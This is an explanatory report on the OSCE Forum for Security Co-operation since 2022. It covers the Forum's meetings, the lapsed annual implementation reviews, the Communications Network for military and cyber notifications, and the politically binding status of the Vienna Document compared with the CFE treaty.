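Eight days before Russia's invasion of Ukraine, the Forum adopted a guide to marking and recording ammunition. Russia joined the consensus but attached an interpretative statement, according to the OSCE's *1001st Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*. The Forum adopted no further decisions for nine months, until all 57 states, including Russia and Ukraine, agreed on 16 November 2022 to a decision on exchanging their yearly military data electronically.

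Routine business suffered in 2022. The Forum's index for that year lists no decision setting an agenda for the yearly discussion of the Code of Conduct or a date for the meeting of national verification chiefs. By the end of the year, the Forum had also not agreed on an agenda for the 2023 review meeting. It had adopted such decisions every year for a long time.

Yet the plenary has kept its old pace, even though the OSCE has been short of money for most of the period since the invasion. The Forum met about 32 times a year between 16 February 2022 and 24 June 2026, when Georgia chaired the OSCE's *1140th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2026), compared with about 30 times a year in the two years before the invasion.

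The OSCE's *1130th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2026) describes a meeting held on 11 March 2026, which France chaired and which lasted more than three hours. About 20 delegations, including Russia, spoke first about the arms control agreement that followed the war in Bosnia, signed thirty years earlier. Ukraine and its supporters then made statements under the heading "Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine", while Russia spoke under a separate item, "Special military operation to demilitarize and denazify Ukraine". At the end, Russia asked about the format of the following week's technical briefing on software for handling the military data that states exchange.

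Adversaries have kept meeting, as supporters of consensus say they will. For the first months of the war, states avoided walking out because they did not want to close one of the last diplomatic channels, though one delegation left the hall on 8 June 2022. The channel's value is harder to judge. Simonet describes angry exchanges and a "bare minimum" of engagement by some states, and four years later much of the plenary still consists of prepared accusations. The question about the software is minor by comparison, but it shows that Russia was still following the practical side of the data exchanges.

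### Two ways of choosing a chair

After Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a number of states cut their participation in the Forum to the minimum, particularly while Belarus held the chair in the spring of 2022. The Forum adopted no decisions in those months. It still had a lawful chair under the rotation, the plenaries continued, and Belgium took over at the end of the term.

No state can block the next chair, so states quarrel over how the current one behaves. At the March 2026 plenary, Russia accused France of using its position as chair to undermine consensus. It argued that the chair is "a technical moderator, not a political referee" and has no right to assess other delegations' statements or to silence them. France remained in the chair, and the next meeting was already scheduled for the following Wednesday.

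The OSCE as a whole chooses its chair by consensus, and in 2026 its states failed to agree on the next one on time. Armenia, Azerbaijan, Austria and Norway all came forward for 2027, but none won the support of every state, according to Ticinonews' *Il nodo sulla presidenza mette a rischio il futuro dell'organizzazione* (2026). On 20 November, Cassis proposed a package covering the chairs from 2027 to 2029, which would allow several candidates to serve in turn (OSCE, 2026). Switzerland had by then been looking for a solution for months, according to La Télé's *Conseil ministériel de l’OSCE* (2026).

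OSCE ministers met in Lugano on 3 and 4 December but did not agree on a country to succeed Switzerland as chair. The American and Russian foreign ministers did not attend (Noovo Info, *L’OSCE clôt sa conférence annuelle sans accord sur sa future présidence*, 2026). The OSCE's announcement (2026) mentioned a call to maintain the organisation's "ability to act". Alexandre Fasel, the Swiss state secretary who closed the meeting, said that without a chair there would be "no more Permanent Council, no more decisions and no more dialogue" (translated by Ziegler, *OSCE summit fails to replace Switzerland as chair country*, 2026).

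That warning seems too sweeping for the Forum, which has its own rotating chair and can meet and adopt decisions without the Permanent Council. The 2027 budget is also in place, so the Forum's support staff in the Secretariat should not lose their funding because the OSCE chair is vacant. On paper, the Forum could open its first plenary of 2027 as usual.

The Forum would be weaker in a crisis if the OSCE had no chair. The chairs of the Forum and the Permanent Council preside together over joint meetings, and in February 2022 Ukraine went to the OSCE's chair to obtain the second emergency session before the invasion. Without a chair, a threatened state could still demand an explanation from its neighbour under the Vienna Document and raise the matter in the Forum, but it is unclear who would convene the Permanent Council to join the discussion.

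## How does the yearly review of implementation work?

The states are supposed to meet once a year, at the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting, to question one another about how they carry out the agreed measures. They had held 32 of these meetings by March 2022, but could not agree to hold one in 2023 or 2024.

### What states may discuss

Under Chapter XI of the Vienna Document, the meeting deals with the present and future implementation of the agreed confidence measures. The OSCE's *Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting*, a notice for one of these meetings, names three matters that the discussion may cover:

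- Questions that arise when states carry out the measures. A delegation might ask why a neighbour reported 200 tanks one December and 260 the next.
- The way the measures operate, including the use of additional equipment during inspections and evaluation visits. Inspectors who want to bring a device that the rules do not mention could raise it here.
- The implications of all the information that the measures produce. A delegation might argue that a neighbour with many exercises just under the 9,000-troop threshold is keeping the rules but defeating their purpose.

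Diplomats from the delegations in Vienna attend the review meeting, along with officials from capitals and officers from the national verification agencies, which carry out inspections abroad and receive foreign inspectors at home. The 2022 meeting was planned for two days, with opening statements, working sessions and a closing session.

Rapporteurs write up the working sessions. The OSCE's *Consolidated Summary of the 2006 Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting* combines their reports with one by the chair, and the OSCE's *Consolidated Summary of the Twentieth Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting* also includes the agenda and working arrangements. The OSCE (2026) classifies consolidated summaries as non-consensus documents in its quarterly list of documents. A summary can therefore include complaints or suggestions that some states reject, but it does not bind any state.

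The meeting produces no findings on whether a state has complied, and it takes no votes. No independent expert assesses the evidence beforehand, and a state that has broken a rule faces no penalty.

### A review older than the Forum

States held the fourteenth review meeting in March 2004 and the thirty-second in March 2022, so they missed no year in between. At the same rate, the first would have been in 1991, a year after the Vienna Document introduced the meeting and a year before the Forum opened.

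The early records also show that the review began outside the Forum. The OSCE's *1st and 2nd Meeting of the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting* is an undated journal of the Consultative Committee of the Conflict Prevention Centre. The committee's next two journals cover four more sittings, ending with the OSCE's *5th and 6th Meeting of the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting*. Simonet explains that the Charter of Paris created this committee in 1990 to discuss the agreed measures and exchange information under them, with a special focus on unusual military activities.

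A later journal, the OSCE's *1st Day of the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting*, is number 63 in the series from the Forum's Special Committee. The committee held its 20th plenary in March 1993 and its 93rd in January 1995, so the journal probably dates from between those months. It shows that states had continued the review in the Forum because the Vienna Document still required it.

### What feeds the meeting

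States bring a year of data and experience to the review. The Conflict Prevention Centre compiles surveys of the information it has received, which help delegations see which states have reported, but it does not judge whether the figures are accurate.

The heads of the national verification centres normally hold their own meeting once a year. Their officers have inspected units at foreign barracks, so they are likely to know of problems that a diplomat who has only read the notifications would probably miss, such as unclear rules or host practices that make inspections difficult.

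Long before the review, the chair uses the plenary to remind states that are late with their information. The Forum set up this procedure, called the Announcing and Reminding Mechanism, by Decision No. 10/02. An OSCE journal shows that the chair used it at a plenary in May 2023 and reported at the same meeting that there was no consensus on holding that year's discussion of the Code of Conduct.

iMARS, the software that Russia asked about at the plenary of 11 March 2026, is also part of this work. It is a reporting system for the military data that states exchange, and delegations saw a demonstration of it in 2020. If states report in one electronic format, others can find gaps and errors more quickly, which would leave more of the review for questions that cannot be settled with software. The system would not help if a state enters false figures or sends none.

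### From a suggestion to a new rule

In March 2004 the states reviewed all the agreed measures and proposed about 40 ways to make the exchanged information more transparent and relevant. In its annual report for that year, the OSCE noted that several of these were already in effect, but did not identify them. Also in 2004, the Forum updated the system states use to exchange military information. The report does not connect this update with the review meeting, so the update may not have resulted from it.

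The review meeting cannot adopt proposals. Suppose an inspection team finds that the host's map of a base does not show the boundaries between units. At the review, the team's government suggests a standard for maps, and the rapporteur includes it in the session report. For the suggestion to become a rule, a state must then take it through the Forum like any other draft decision.

Most suggestions cannot have led to a decision. Simonet counts 33 substantive decisions on the Vienna Document between 1995 and 2011, about two a year, while the 2004 meeting alone produced some 40 proposals. This comparison somewhat understates the meeting's effect, because one decision can settle several proposals and some proposals need no decision at all. For example, a government can start providing better maps on its own.

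None of the nine review meetings from 2014 to 2022 led to a change in the Vienna Document, though the states could still agree to meet. At the OSCE's *802nd Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* in 2015, Ukraine and Russia made opposing statements about the conflict in Ukraine, and the Forum then adopted the dates and venue of the twenty-sixth review meeting. But by then the meeting's practical value depended on what governments were prepared to change on their own.

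### Can states review one another?

One argument for this kind of review is that governments face questions from people who know the subject. A foreign ministry can give a vague reply to a vague complaint, but this is harder when the officer asking the question has visited the unit concerned and officers from many other states are listening. States may also admit mistakes more readily when doing so cannot lead to a formal finding against them. According to Glod, the meeting has been an important forum for discussing and agreeing on how to adapt many of the OSCE's tools for dealing with conflict.

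Some support for this comes from the Black Sea, where states have a separate agreement on naval confidence measures. They met every year to review it, exchange news and discuss concerns. Glod judges that the agreement was effective until Russia invaded Crimea in 2014, although its measures were modest, mainly exchanges of naval documents and port visits every five years.

One argument against the yearly review is that it relies on embarrassment, which only works on governments that mind it. Glod points out that states can disregard their commitments in the Forum without significant consequences. A yearly discussion does not change that. Glod makes a similar criticism of the OSCE's other yearly review in this field, the Annual Security Review Conference, which looks at security policy more broadly. According to the OSCE, the June 2004 conference produced more than 100 proposals. Glod thinks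 the conference's recommendations have often remained rhetorical because carrying them out depends entirely on each state's political will.

In February 2022, Belarus responded to questions the Baltic states had asked under the Vienna Document about its exercise with Russia. In the EU's view (2022), Belarus pretended to follow the letter of the procedure but not its spirit, and gave no credible explanation for the Russian forces on its territory. At a review meeting, other governments can say that an answer was worthless and the answering government can deny it, but nobody present has the authority to settle the question.

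An independent assessor would hardly have made a difference in this case, because Russia invaded ten days after the Baltic request and no assessor's report could have stopped it. An assessor might do more in slower disputes, such as one over a state that keeps splitting its exercises to stay below the threshold. Such a state can now dismiss each complaint as a rival's opinion, which would be harder to do with a neutral assessor's finding.

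Peer review seems good at correcting honest errors and unclear rules, but it can do little about a government that breaks the rules on purpose.

### The thirty-second meeting, March 2022

The 2022 review opened days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The EU, which would have preferred a postponement, told the meeting that the idea of assessing military transparency on such a day was "simply a mockery".

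The EU condemned the invasion at the opening and announced that it would not take part in the working sessions. Nine other countries, including Ukraine, Georgia and Norway, aligned themselves with the statement, which with the EU's 27 members made 36 of the 57 participating States. Norway's position was slightly odd because it had also helped prepare the meeting, for which the EU thanked it, Uzbekistan and the Conflict Prevention Centre.

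The EU accused Russia of a "total negation" of the Vienna Document through its persistent failure to implement it over several years, especially in the weeks before the invasion. It asked for the statement to be attached to the day's journal. The meeting still allowed the EU to put its accusation on the record with Russia present, but the states with the most serious questions had decided that discussing them was pointless.

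The refusal was understandable, because a technical session on inspection equipment, with Russian officers attending while Russian troops were outside Kyiv, would have suggested that the system was still working more or less normally. But it also meant that the remaining 21 states could not properly review measures that all 57 were supposed to carry out.

The meeting nevertheless took place in Vienna and by video link on 1 and 2 March 2022, and Uzbekistan later reported to the Forum on the closing session, according to the OSCE's *1004th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*. Glod lists 2022 among the years without a review meeting, which the Forum's journal contradicts, although Glod is not far wrong in substance.

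### No agreement to meet

There was no review meeting in 2023 or 2024. The OSCE's annual report for 2023 says the Forum's annual meetings were not held because the states did not all agree. For 2024, the OSCE told ministers that the chairs had concluded, "despite best efforts", that the states did not agree on holding these meetings in the security situation at the time. One state, which the report does not name, had regularly blocked even plenaries with only standing items on the agenda.

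It is unclear whether the states managed to hold a review in 2025. By October 2025, they had not reached consensus on the 2026 review. The OSCE's document list for the first quarter of 2026 includes every Forum plenary from 21 January to 18 March but nothing from a review meeting. The 2004 and 2022 meetings were in March, so the usual time for a review had probably passed without one.

Chairs found substitutes for some of the other meetings that were not held. According to an OSCE report, in 2023 states received an informal briefing on small arms and ammunition projects instead of the annual meeting on that subject, and a security dialogue replaced the yearly discussion of the Code of Conduct. The report mentions no substitute for the review meeting.

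Security dialogues are an uncertain replacement because states can block their agendas too. Three of the 15 dialogues planned for 2023 did not take place because states blocked their agendas, and the chairs organised side events on the same topics instead. Bosnia and Herzegovina arranged one on the value of regional initiatives for arms control. In 2024, eight of 11 planned dialogues went ahead, according to the OSCE.

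Most states still exchanged their military data in 2023, although some withheld theirs. Delegations could also raise complaints in the plenary, but it is poorly suited to detailed questions, such as whether an inspection team may use a particular device. Without the review, the officers who carry out the measures have no regular meeting of all 57 states where they can discuss each measure in turn.

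Glod proposes a narrow version of "consensus minus one" for decisions such as adopting discussion agendas. This could have allowed a meeting that a single state was blocking to go ahead, but the states would first have to adopt the exception by consensus.

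## How do states send each other notifications?

States exchange military data over the OSCE's Communications Network, and most continued to do so in 2023, although they held no review meeting. According to the OSCE's *Communications Network*, an online guide to the system, it has about 150 end-user stations spread across almost all of the 57 capitals. Many capitals have more than one station because foreign ministries, defence ministries, verification agencies and cyber security agencies may all need access.

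Each station has a personal computer and a device that encrypts everything sent between the computer and Vienna over the internet. The Conflict Prevention Centre runs the servers day and night at a secure site in Vienna. States use one program for formal messages, another for their yearly data on forces, and a third to analyse everything they have exchanged since the network began.

### From one ministry to the other capitals

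When the American defence department has to announce an exercise in Europe, its officials fill in a standard form with a fixed place for each fact, such as the dates or the number of tanks. The Forum adopted forms for the current Vienna Document in the OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 2/12*. Under the 1994 rules, the headings on such forms appeared, whenever possible, in all six working languages (English, French, German, Italian, Russian and Spanish), so an officer in Tashkent could find the number of tanks without knowing English.

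The draft then goes to a State Department office that also exchanges nuclear arms control messages with Russia. The U.S. Nuclear Risk Reduction Center's *NRRC Watch Center* describes how this office worked around 2012. Watch officers, working in three eight-hour shifts, proofread each draft and checked that it was on the right form and met the rules. Other staff then reviewed it again, and the office sent the notice within the required period. The office always wrote in English and left translation to the recipients.

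The server in Vienna forwards the message to all the addressees. Delivery to every connected state once took up to 30 minutes, but after a 2003 upgrade it took an average of 30 seconds, according to a 2004 study by the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

The American officers translated foreign notices, the most urgent first, and sent them to the agencies concerned. If a message could not wait for a written version, they telephoned military and intelligence officials on secure lines. The standard forms made translation easier, and a computer could do some of it.

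Few governments can afford an office like this, but the 1994 rules required every state to have a contact point that could send and receive messages at any hour. Constant contact matters more for an inspection than for an exercise announced six weeks ahead. Under the 1999 rules, a request for an inspection must arrive at least 36 hours before the team enters the country, and the host has 24 hours to reply. If the request sits in an empty office overnight, the host loses much of that time.

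Under the 1994 rules, reprinted in IFSH (1997), every message counted as an official communication from the sending state, and any state in doubt about a message could ask for clarification. A state could reject a message that had nothing to do with an agreed measure, provided it told all the other states. A month before each yearly review, the Conflict Prevention Centre asked states to confirm or correct the annual data they had sent.

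If a station breaks down, the government can still send notifications through its embassies or its delegation in Vienna. The rules described the network as an addition to diplomatic channels.

### From The Hague to Vienna

In the 1980s states could send these messages only through diplomatic channels. The Vienna Document 1990 called for a direct network between capitals, but the first serious crisis came before it was ready. On 27 June 1991, after Yugoslavia had ordered its army to take control of the borders of Slovenia and Croatia, Austria invoked the new procedure for unusual military activities. Yugoslavia replied within the 48-hour limit, but Austria found the reply unsatisfactory and obtained a meeting of all the states on 1 July. The procedure could therefore work without the network.

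Some governments already wanted to use the network for more than routine notices. In May 1991 the American and German foreign ministers, James Baker and Hans-Dietrich Genscher, proposed using the Conflict Prevention Centre's communications as an emergency "hotline" between capitals. NATO did not explicitly support this, but in June, as the Yugoslav crisis approached, the CSCE's foreign ministers agreed that states should preferably use the network for all emergency communications.

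The Netherlands set up the network and ran it for its first decade. SIPRI dates its start to November 1991 and the OSCE to 1992. A computer in the Dutch foreign ministry received each message and relayed it to the addressees. By the end of 1992, 27 of the 53 participating States had joined. Some of the others preferred to work through their embassies, and some lacked the money or equipment. A few small states that had promised to join said they no longer intended to.

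These gaps were less serious than they appear from the numbers, because every state with significant armed forces had joined. By mid-decade, governments saw the network as part of the system of confidence measures, and a state could no longer simply refuse to take part.

In 1999 the states began replacing the equipment and software, partly to avoid computer failures at the turn of the millennium. By early 2000, 34 states, the OSCE and NATO had new stations, but 12 countries had not yet ordered theirs. The price of a station was one obstacle, and some countries had trouble setting up a reliable connection.

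The OSCE's *Secretariat established in Vienna* describes plans for a CSCE Secretariat in Vienna, under which the Conflict Prevention Centre would be responsible for the network. But the central computer stayed in the Netherlands until the Dutch stopped hosting it on 1 July 2001. On 20 June, the Forum had adopted a back-up procedure, described in the OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 3/01*. The mail server moved to Vienna in early September and resumed operation on 1 October.

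The 2003 upgrade moved the network to the internet and cut its running costs sharply. By the end of that year it had 47 participating States, which suggests that cost had kept some governments out. At the end of 2005, states were again moving to new stations. The OSCE's *Journal of the 469th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* has a progress report attached.

### Who manages the network

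Until 1999, a chapter of the Vienna Document set the rules for the network. On 6 October 1999 the Forum adopted Decision No. 5/99, which replaced that chapter with a separate OSCE Communications Network Document that had a broader scope. The Vienna Document 1999 only referred to the relevant OSCE documents, which is why the current version has no chapter on communications. The Forum can therefore change the network's rules without reopening the Vienna Document, which is useful because the network's technology dates much faster than rules on inspections. The OSCE still lists Decision 5/99 as the source of the network's role and mandate.

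The Communications Group, which dates from the 1994 rules, oversees the network. Its members are experts from the national delegations. Under those rules it met at least twice a year to discuss procedures, message formats and new technology, and it could draft decisions for the Forum but not adopt them.

An official from the Conflict Prevention Centre runs the group, not the Forum's rotating chair. This seems sensible, because replacing a computer system takes years. In June 2000, for example, the Forum asked technical experts to design the next version of the network. The OSCE signed a contract in the autumn of 2002, and the new system was working in 2003.

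The states shared the network's costs under two decisions, which the 1994 rules cite. Governments also had to order their own stations, and in the early 1990s NATO countries, especially Britain and the United States, planned to give the former Soviet republics equipment and training. Today the servers depend on the Conflict Prevention Centre, which is part of the OSCE, and OSCE states could not agree on a regular budget for five years.

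### One network for three agreements

Parties to the CFE and Open Skies treaties used the same network to send each other the notifications those treaties required. All the parties were OSCE states, and many of the same officials dealt with both treaties and the Vienna Document. The 1994 rules allowed states to agree on additional uses of the network. After the upgrade that began in 1999, one program handled notifications under all three agreements.

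Because the agreements shared one system, governments did not have to buy and staff a separate one for each. An officer who had learned to send inspection notices under the Vienna Document, which is politically binding, could use the same equipment to send them under the CFE treaty, which is legally binding.

Because the agreements share a network, states also had a reason to maintain it when one agreement was in trouble. Russia has left both treaties but still takes part in the Vienna Document, so the other states still need a way to exchange notices with it. But a failure of the central servers would interrupt messages under every agreement at once.

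SIPRI put the traffic at about 250,000 delivered messages a year around 2004. If that figure counts each notice 46 times, once for each state receiving it, states sent roughly 15 notices a day. Few of these can have concerned large exercises, since states gave notice of only one under the Vienna Document in 2003. Most were probably routine, such as inspection notices, yearly data and messages under the two treaties.

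The OSCE's guide to the network gives the current number of stations but not the number of messages, so it is hard to say how traffic has changed. Treaty traffic has presumably shrunk since Russia left.

### What an embassy or a hotline cannot do

The network can deliver the same text to every connected state within minutes. If a government sent the notice through its embassies instead, some recipients would get it days after others, possibly in different translations. Many small states also do not have an embassy in every OSCE capital. A hotline is faster than embassies, but it usually connects only two governments, so the others have to rely on what those two choose to tell them.

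The network also leaves a record of notices. If a government says it announced an exercise 42 days ahead, the others can look up when the notice arrived and what it contained, and compare it with notices from earlier years.

Another advantage is regular use. A paper from the Stanley Center (2023) makes this argument about the American and Russian nuclear risk reduction centres, which have exchanged arms control messages since the late 1980s. Routine messages kept a channel open between the two governments even when they had little other contact, and either side could use it for an urgent message in a crisis. The paper concedes that it is difficult to measure how much the centres have reduced the risk of war.

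The argument probably holds for the OSCE's network too. Officers who exchange notices every week know that the equipment works and who will answer. If they had only an emergency line that nobody had used for a year, they would have to find this out during the emergency. But this advantage depends on states having routine notices to send, and they have fewer when an agreement ends.

The network cannot ensure that messages are true. In June 1999 Russia held Zapad-99, an exercise that simulated a NATO attack on Belarus and the Russian region of Kaliningrad. It allegedly involved up to 50,000 troops, more than five times the level at which a state must give notice. When Germany asked for clarification, Russia replied that the exercise had not reached the notifiable level. Other states needed inspectors or their own intelligence to check this claim.

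### Opening the network to cyber security

A cyberattack can cause the misunderstandings that confidence measures are meant to prevent. *Promoting Cyber Stability between States* (Radicevic, 2018) gives the example of an attack on one country's energy system in which much of the harmful traffic comes from a second country. The second government may have launched the attack, or criminals may have routed it through computers there without the government's knowledge. If the two governments can exchange information securely in the first few hours, the victim is less likely to accuse or retaliate against the wrong party.

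The Permanent Council began work on this in April 2012, when its Decision No. 1039 set up an informal working group. In December 2013, Decision No. 1106 introduced 11 voluntary measures, including sharing views on threats, naming national contact points and consulting when an incident causes tension. Decision No. 1202 added five more in March 2016. One of these encourages activities that support protected communication channels and clarify how governments should handle requests about incidents.

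The 2013 cyber measures named the Communications Network as a way to exchange views, but only "subject to the relevant OSCE decision". The Permanent Council had written the measures, but the Forum was responsible for the network's rules. About four years later, in 2017, the Forum adopted Decision No. 5/17, which allowed states to use the network in support of all three Council decisions. The states thus avoided building a second secure system.

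Unlike the Vienna Document, the cyber measures do not require a state to report anything. Each government decides what to share, and a state that says nothing about an attack breaks no commitment. This probably made agreement easier, since governments are reluctant to reveal their weaknesses or cyber capabilities. It also means that other states can infer very little from silence on the network.

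States have agreed on nine standard templates for cyber messages, which they can use to report an incident, ask for information, express concern or request consultations. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures*, a study by the think tank interface, reports that most states now have access to the network for cyber messages and mainly send threat reports. It rates the measure on using the network as widely implemented, but also notes that only some states regularly use it to share threat information. The rating seems to reflect access more than use.

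Germany and Switzerland led work on a procedure for consultations after a serious incident. States tested it in a simulated crisis in 2024 and practised it again in 2025, this time with the network, contact points and templates. interface found no case in which a government had used the procedure in a real incident.

There is better evidence that governments use the contact points. All but one of the 57 states have named at least one, up from about 60% in 2015. The Czech Republic used them during the COVID-19 pandemic to warn other states of attacks on hospitals, and Kazakhstan used them to ask another government for information during an incident. The OSCE keeps the contact details and tests how quickly the contacts respond on a separate online platform, so these examples do not show that the Communications Network works in a cyber crisis.

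People from 51 states attended the contact points' annual meeting in Vienna in June 2024, the OSCE reported. Attendance fell to 41 states in June 2025 and stayed there in June 2026. At the 2026 meeting, the contact points discussed how to develop the Communications Network and use it more, according to the OSCE. The Forum had opened the network to cyber messages nine years earlier, but governments are apparently still working out what they want to use it for.

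## What does "politically binding" mean, and why did states choose it?

The Vienna Document is politically binding, which means that states expect one another to keep its undertakings but cannot take one another to court over a breach. The CFE treaty was legally binding, although governments sent notices under both agreements over the same network.

### The words the states chose

The last chapter of the Vienna Document 2011 states that its measures are "politically binding" and come into force on 1 December 2011. The phrase goes back to a CSCE meeting in Madrid, where the states agreed in 1983 to hold the talks that produced the Stockholm Document. The mandate for those talks, which the CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference on Confidence and Security Building Measures* repeats, required new measures to be "of military significance and politically binding".

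Neither text defines "politically binding". The idea comes from the CSCE's *Helsinki Final Act* of 1975, in which the leaders of 35 states declared "their determination to act in accordance with the provisions". They asked Finland to send the text to the UN Secretary-General, but added that it was "not eligible for registration under Article 102" of the UN Charter. Article 102 requires UN members to register every treaty and international agreement with the UN, and a state cannot rely on an unregistered treaty before a UN body such as the International Court of Justice. By ruling out registration, the leaders showed that the Final Act was not a treaty.

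The states indicated only indirectly that the Final Act was not a treaty, because the Soviet Union, Switzerland and Romania objected to saying so explicitly in the text. Finland was plainer in its letter to the UN, explaining that the text could not be registered "as would be the case were it a matter of a treaty".

The section on military manoeuvres, the forerunner of the Vienna Document, was the part of the Final Act that most resembled a treaty. It listed things that states "will" do, which sounded like a legal obligation. As a precaution, the United States stated that it did not regard the section as legally binding, and no delegation objected, according to *The Helsinki Declaration* (1976) by Harold Russell, a leading member of the American delegation.

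States were more direct at the end of the CSCE's *Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security* (1994), where they called its provisions politically binding and concluded that the Code was therefore not eligible for registration. In the preamble, they also confirmed that nothing in the Code weakened the UN Charter or other international law. This matters because OSCE texts often repeat duties that states already have. For example, a government that attacks its neighbour breaks the Charter, whatever the status of the OSCE documents that repeat the ban on the use of force.

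### What follows from the status

Soon after Helsinki, the lawyer Oscar Schachter argued in *The Twilight Existence of Nonbinding International Agreements* (1977) that an agreement is legally binding if the parties intend it to be. The precision of the wording is a poor guide to their intention, since many treaties of friendship are vague but binding, and governments sometimes make very precise promises without legal force. In the Vienna Document, for example, states made a political commitment to give at least 42 days' notice of military activities involving 9,000 or more troops.

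If a state breaks a non-binding agreement, the others have no legal claim to reparation and no judicial remedy. Schachter insists that this does not make states free to ignore the agreement. Governments may regard such a promise as controlling their actions, even though they reject legal responsibility for breaking it.

A political promise can also have some legal effects. In 1946 governments agreed informally in London on how to divide seats on the UN Security Council. If a government takes part in such an agreement and later challenges the election of a council member, Schachter thinks the UN could reasonably refuse to hear the challenge, because the other governments had relied on the agreement. Lawyers call this principle estoppel.

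Comparing the closing articles of the *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE)* with the rules for the Vienna Document shows the practical differences most clearly.

| | CFE treaty | Vienna Document |
|---|---|---|
| Ratification | Every party, under its own constitution | None |
| Entry into force | Ten days after all the listed states have deposited their ratifications | On the date given in the text |
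| Amendment | All parties approve the change, then all ratify it | The Forum decides by consensus, normally with immediate effect |
| Reservations | No clause in the closing articles; general treaty law applies | A state may attach a reservation or interpretative statement to the decision |
| Suspension | No clause; general treaty law allows it in limited cases | No clause |
| Withdrawal | At least 150 days' notice, with reasons; the parties must confer within 21 days of the notice | No clause |
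| Remedies for breach | Legal responsibility; a party may raise the matter in the Joint Consultative Group or request an extraordinary conference | Questions, inspections, the crisis procedure and public criticism |

The remedies for breaching a legally binding agreement and a politically binding one differ less than one might expect. The CFE treaty gave no court the power to settle disputes, and its Joint Consultative Group decided by consensus, so a party accused of a breach could block a finding against itself. The treaty's legal status did give the other parties a firmer basis for responding, because general treaty law allowed them to suspend their own obligations after a serious breach.

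States can qualify their consent to a politically binding document, as they can to a treaty. When the Forum reissued the Vienna Document in 2011, Turkey and Cyprus attached interpretative statements to the decision, according to the OSCE's *Journal of the 665th Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation*.

### A commitment with a start date and no exit

The final chapter of the Vienna Document 2011 contains no procedure for leaving or suspending it, so a state that stops applying it does not have to give notice or explain why. A party leaving the CFE Treaty, by contrast, must explain which extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk.

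The text of the Vienna Document does not settle whether a state may leave on its own, and governments have mostly avoided the question. One reading is that a state may leave at any time, since it has no legal obligation to stay. Another is that the commitment continues until all the states agree to end it, because they adopted it by consensus and provided no other way out.

Russia's position since 2022 shows how unclear the status of a politically binding document can be. In August 2022 its defence minister, Sergey Shoigu, called the Vienna Document "formally in force" but saw no prospect of carrying it out (Rosa-Hernández, 2023, *How Russia's retreat from the Vienna Document information exchange undermines European security*). In March 2023 Russia confirmed that it was withholding its yearly data, but its delegation reportedly said it was not renouncing its obligation. In December 2025 the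 German Federal Foreign Office's *The Vienna Document on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures* (2025) still described the document as applicable and politically binding for all 57 states.

The advantage is that a state can resume taking part after stopping by sending its next set of data, without negotiating or ratifying anything. The disadvantage is that the other states cannot easily tell a temporary lapse from a permanent departure, and no rule obliges anyone to call a meeting to find out.

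The CFE treaty was not much clearer about suspension. On 14 July 2007 Russia announced that it would suspend its obligations after 150 days, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) notes in its edition of the treaty. Russia was applying the notice period for withdrawal to suspension, which the treaty did not provide for.

### Speed, with a qualification

States twice completed a version of the Vienna Document and a CFE agreement within days of each other. The first time, they finished the Vienna Document on 17 November 1990 and signed the CFE treaty two days later. The Vienna Document took effect on 1 January 1991, but the treaty could not fully take effect until 9 November 1992 because some states had not yet ratified it.

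By then the Soviet Union, one of the signatories, no longer existed. The parties held extraordinary conferences in Vienna in June 1991 and in Oslo in June 1992, and the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (1993) includes the final documents of both. The negotiators had evidently expected some delay, because they attached a protocol that allowed certain provisions to apply provisionally.

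In the second case, states adopted the Vienna Document 1999 on 16 November, and on 19 November the CFE parties signed an agreement adapting their treaty to a Europe without the Warsaw Pact. The Vienna Document took effect six weeks later, but the adapted treaty never did. NATO countries refused to ratify it until Russia ended its military presence in Moldova and Georgia, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

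Ratification gives governments a second opportunity to set conditions after they have negotiated a treaty. The Vienna Document did not need ratification, so bargaining ended when the Forum adopted the text. This allows the measures to take effect sooner, but it leaves a government with less to bargain with if another state breaks a related promise soon afterwards.

The political form only shortens the last step, though, which is bringing an agreed text into force. The 2011 edition came into force the day after its adoption, but the OSCE welcomed it as the end of an 11-year deadlock. Governments that disagree about what to disclose can take just as long to negotiate a political text as a treaty.

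### No vote in parliament

A government can usually accept a political commitment without asking its parliament. In the United States, a 1972 law required the Secretary of State to send Congress every international agreement other than a treaty within 60 days of its entry into force. The State Department did not count documents with only "political or moral weight" as international agreements, so the law did not cover texts like the Helsinki Final Act. Schachter saw no constitutional reason why Congress could not ask for these too, and in December 2022 Congress extended the reporting duty to significant non-binding instruments.

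Avoiding a legislative vote saves time and removes one possible veto, but it also leaves the legislature uncommitted. In 1908 Japan agreed informally to curb the emigration of labourers to the United States, on the understanding that the United States would not pass discriminatory laws to exclude Japanese people. Both governments kept to this agreement for nearly two decades. In 1924 Congress, which had never approved it, passed an immigration law that discriminated against Japanese people, and the agreement ended.

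Schachter rightly uses the case to show that states can keep promises that have no legal force for a long time. The case also shows that such promises may depend on the officials who made them. Congress could also have overridden a treaty, but doing so would have broken a commitment that the Senate had approved.

This risk is probably modest for the Vienna Document. Governments can exchange data and receive inspectors mainly by giving orders to their own armed forces, so they seldom need new laws. The risk would be greater for measures that bind private companies, since ministers often need legislation to make a company disclose information.

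### Frontiers and human rights

Besides convenience, Western governments had a political reason to avoid a treaty in Helsinki. Russell notes that the Soviet Union had first proposed a European security conference and treaty in 1954. By the 1970s it wanted all participants to regard the existing frontiers in Europe as inviolable "now and in the future". For Western governments, a treaty in those terms would have come close to legally settling the Second World War with Germany divided and Eastern Europe under Soviet control.

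A political text let Western governments agree that nobody should change frontiers by force, while avoiding giving the existing ones a new legal status. The West German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, told parliament in July 1975 that the conference "has not finalized the status quo in Europe". Many American commentators were unconvinced and accused President Gerald Ford of recognising Soviet domination for little in return. The State Department played down the conference and pointed out that it had produced nothing legally binding.

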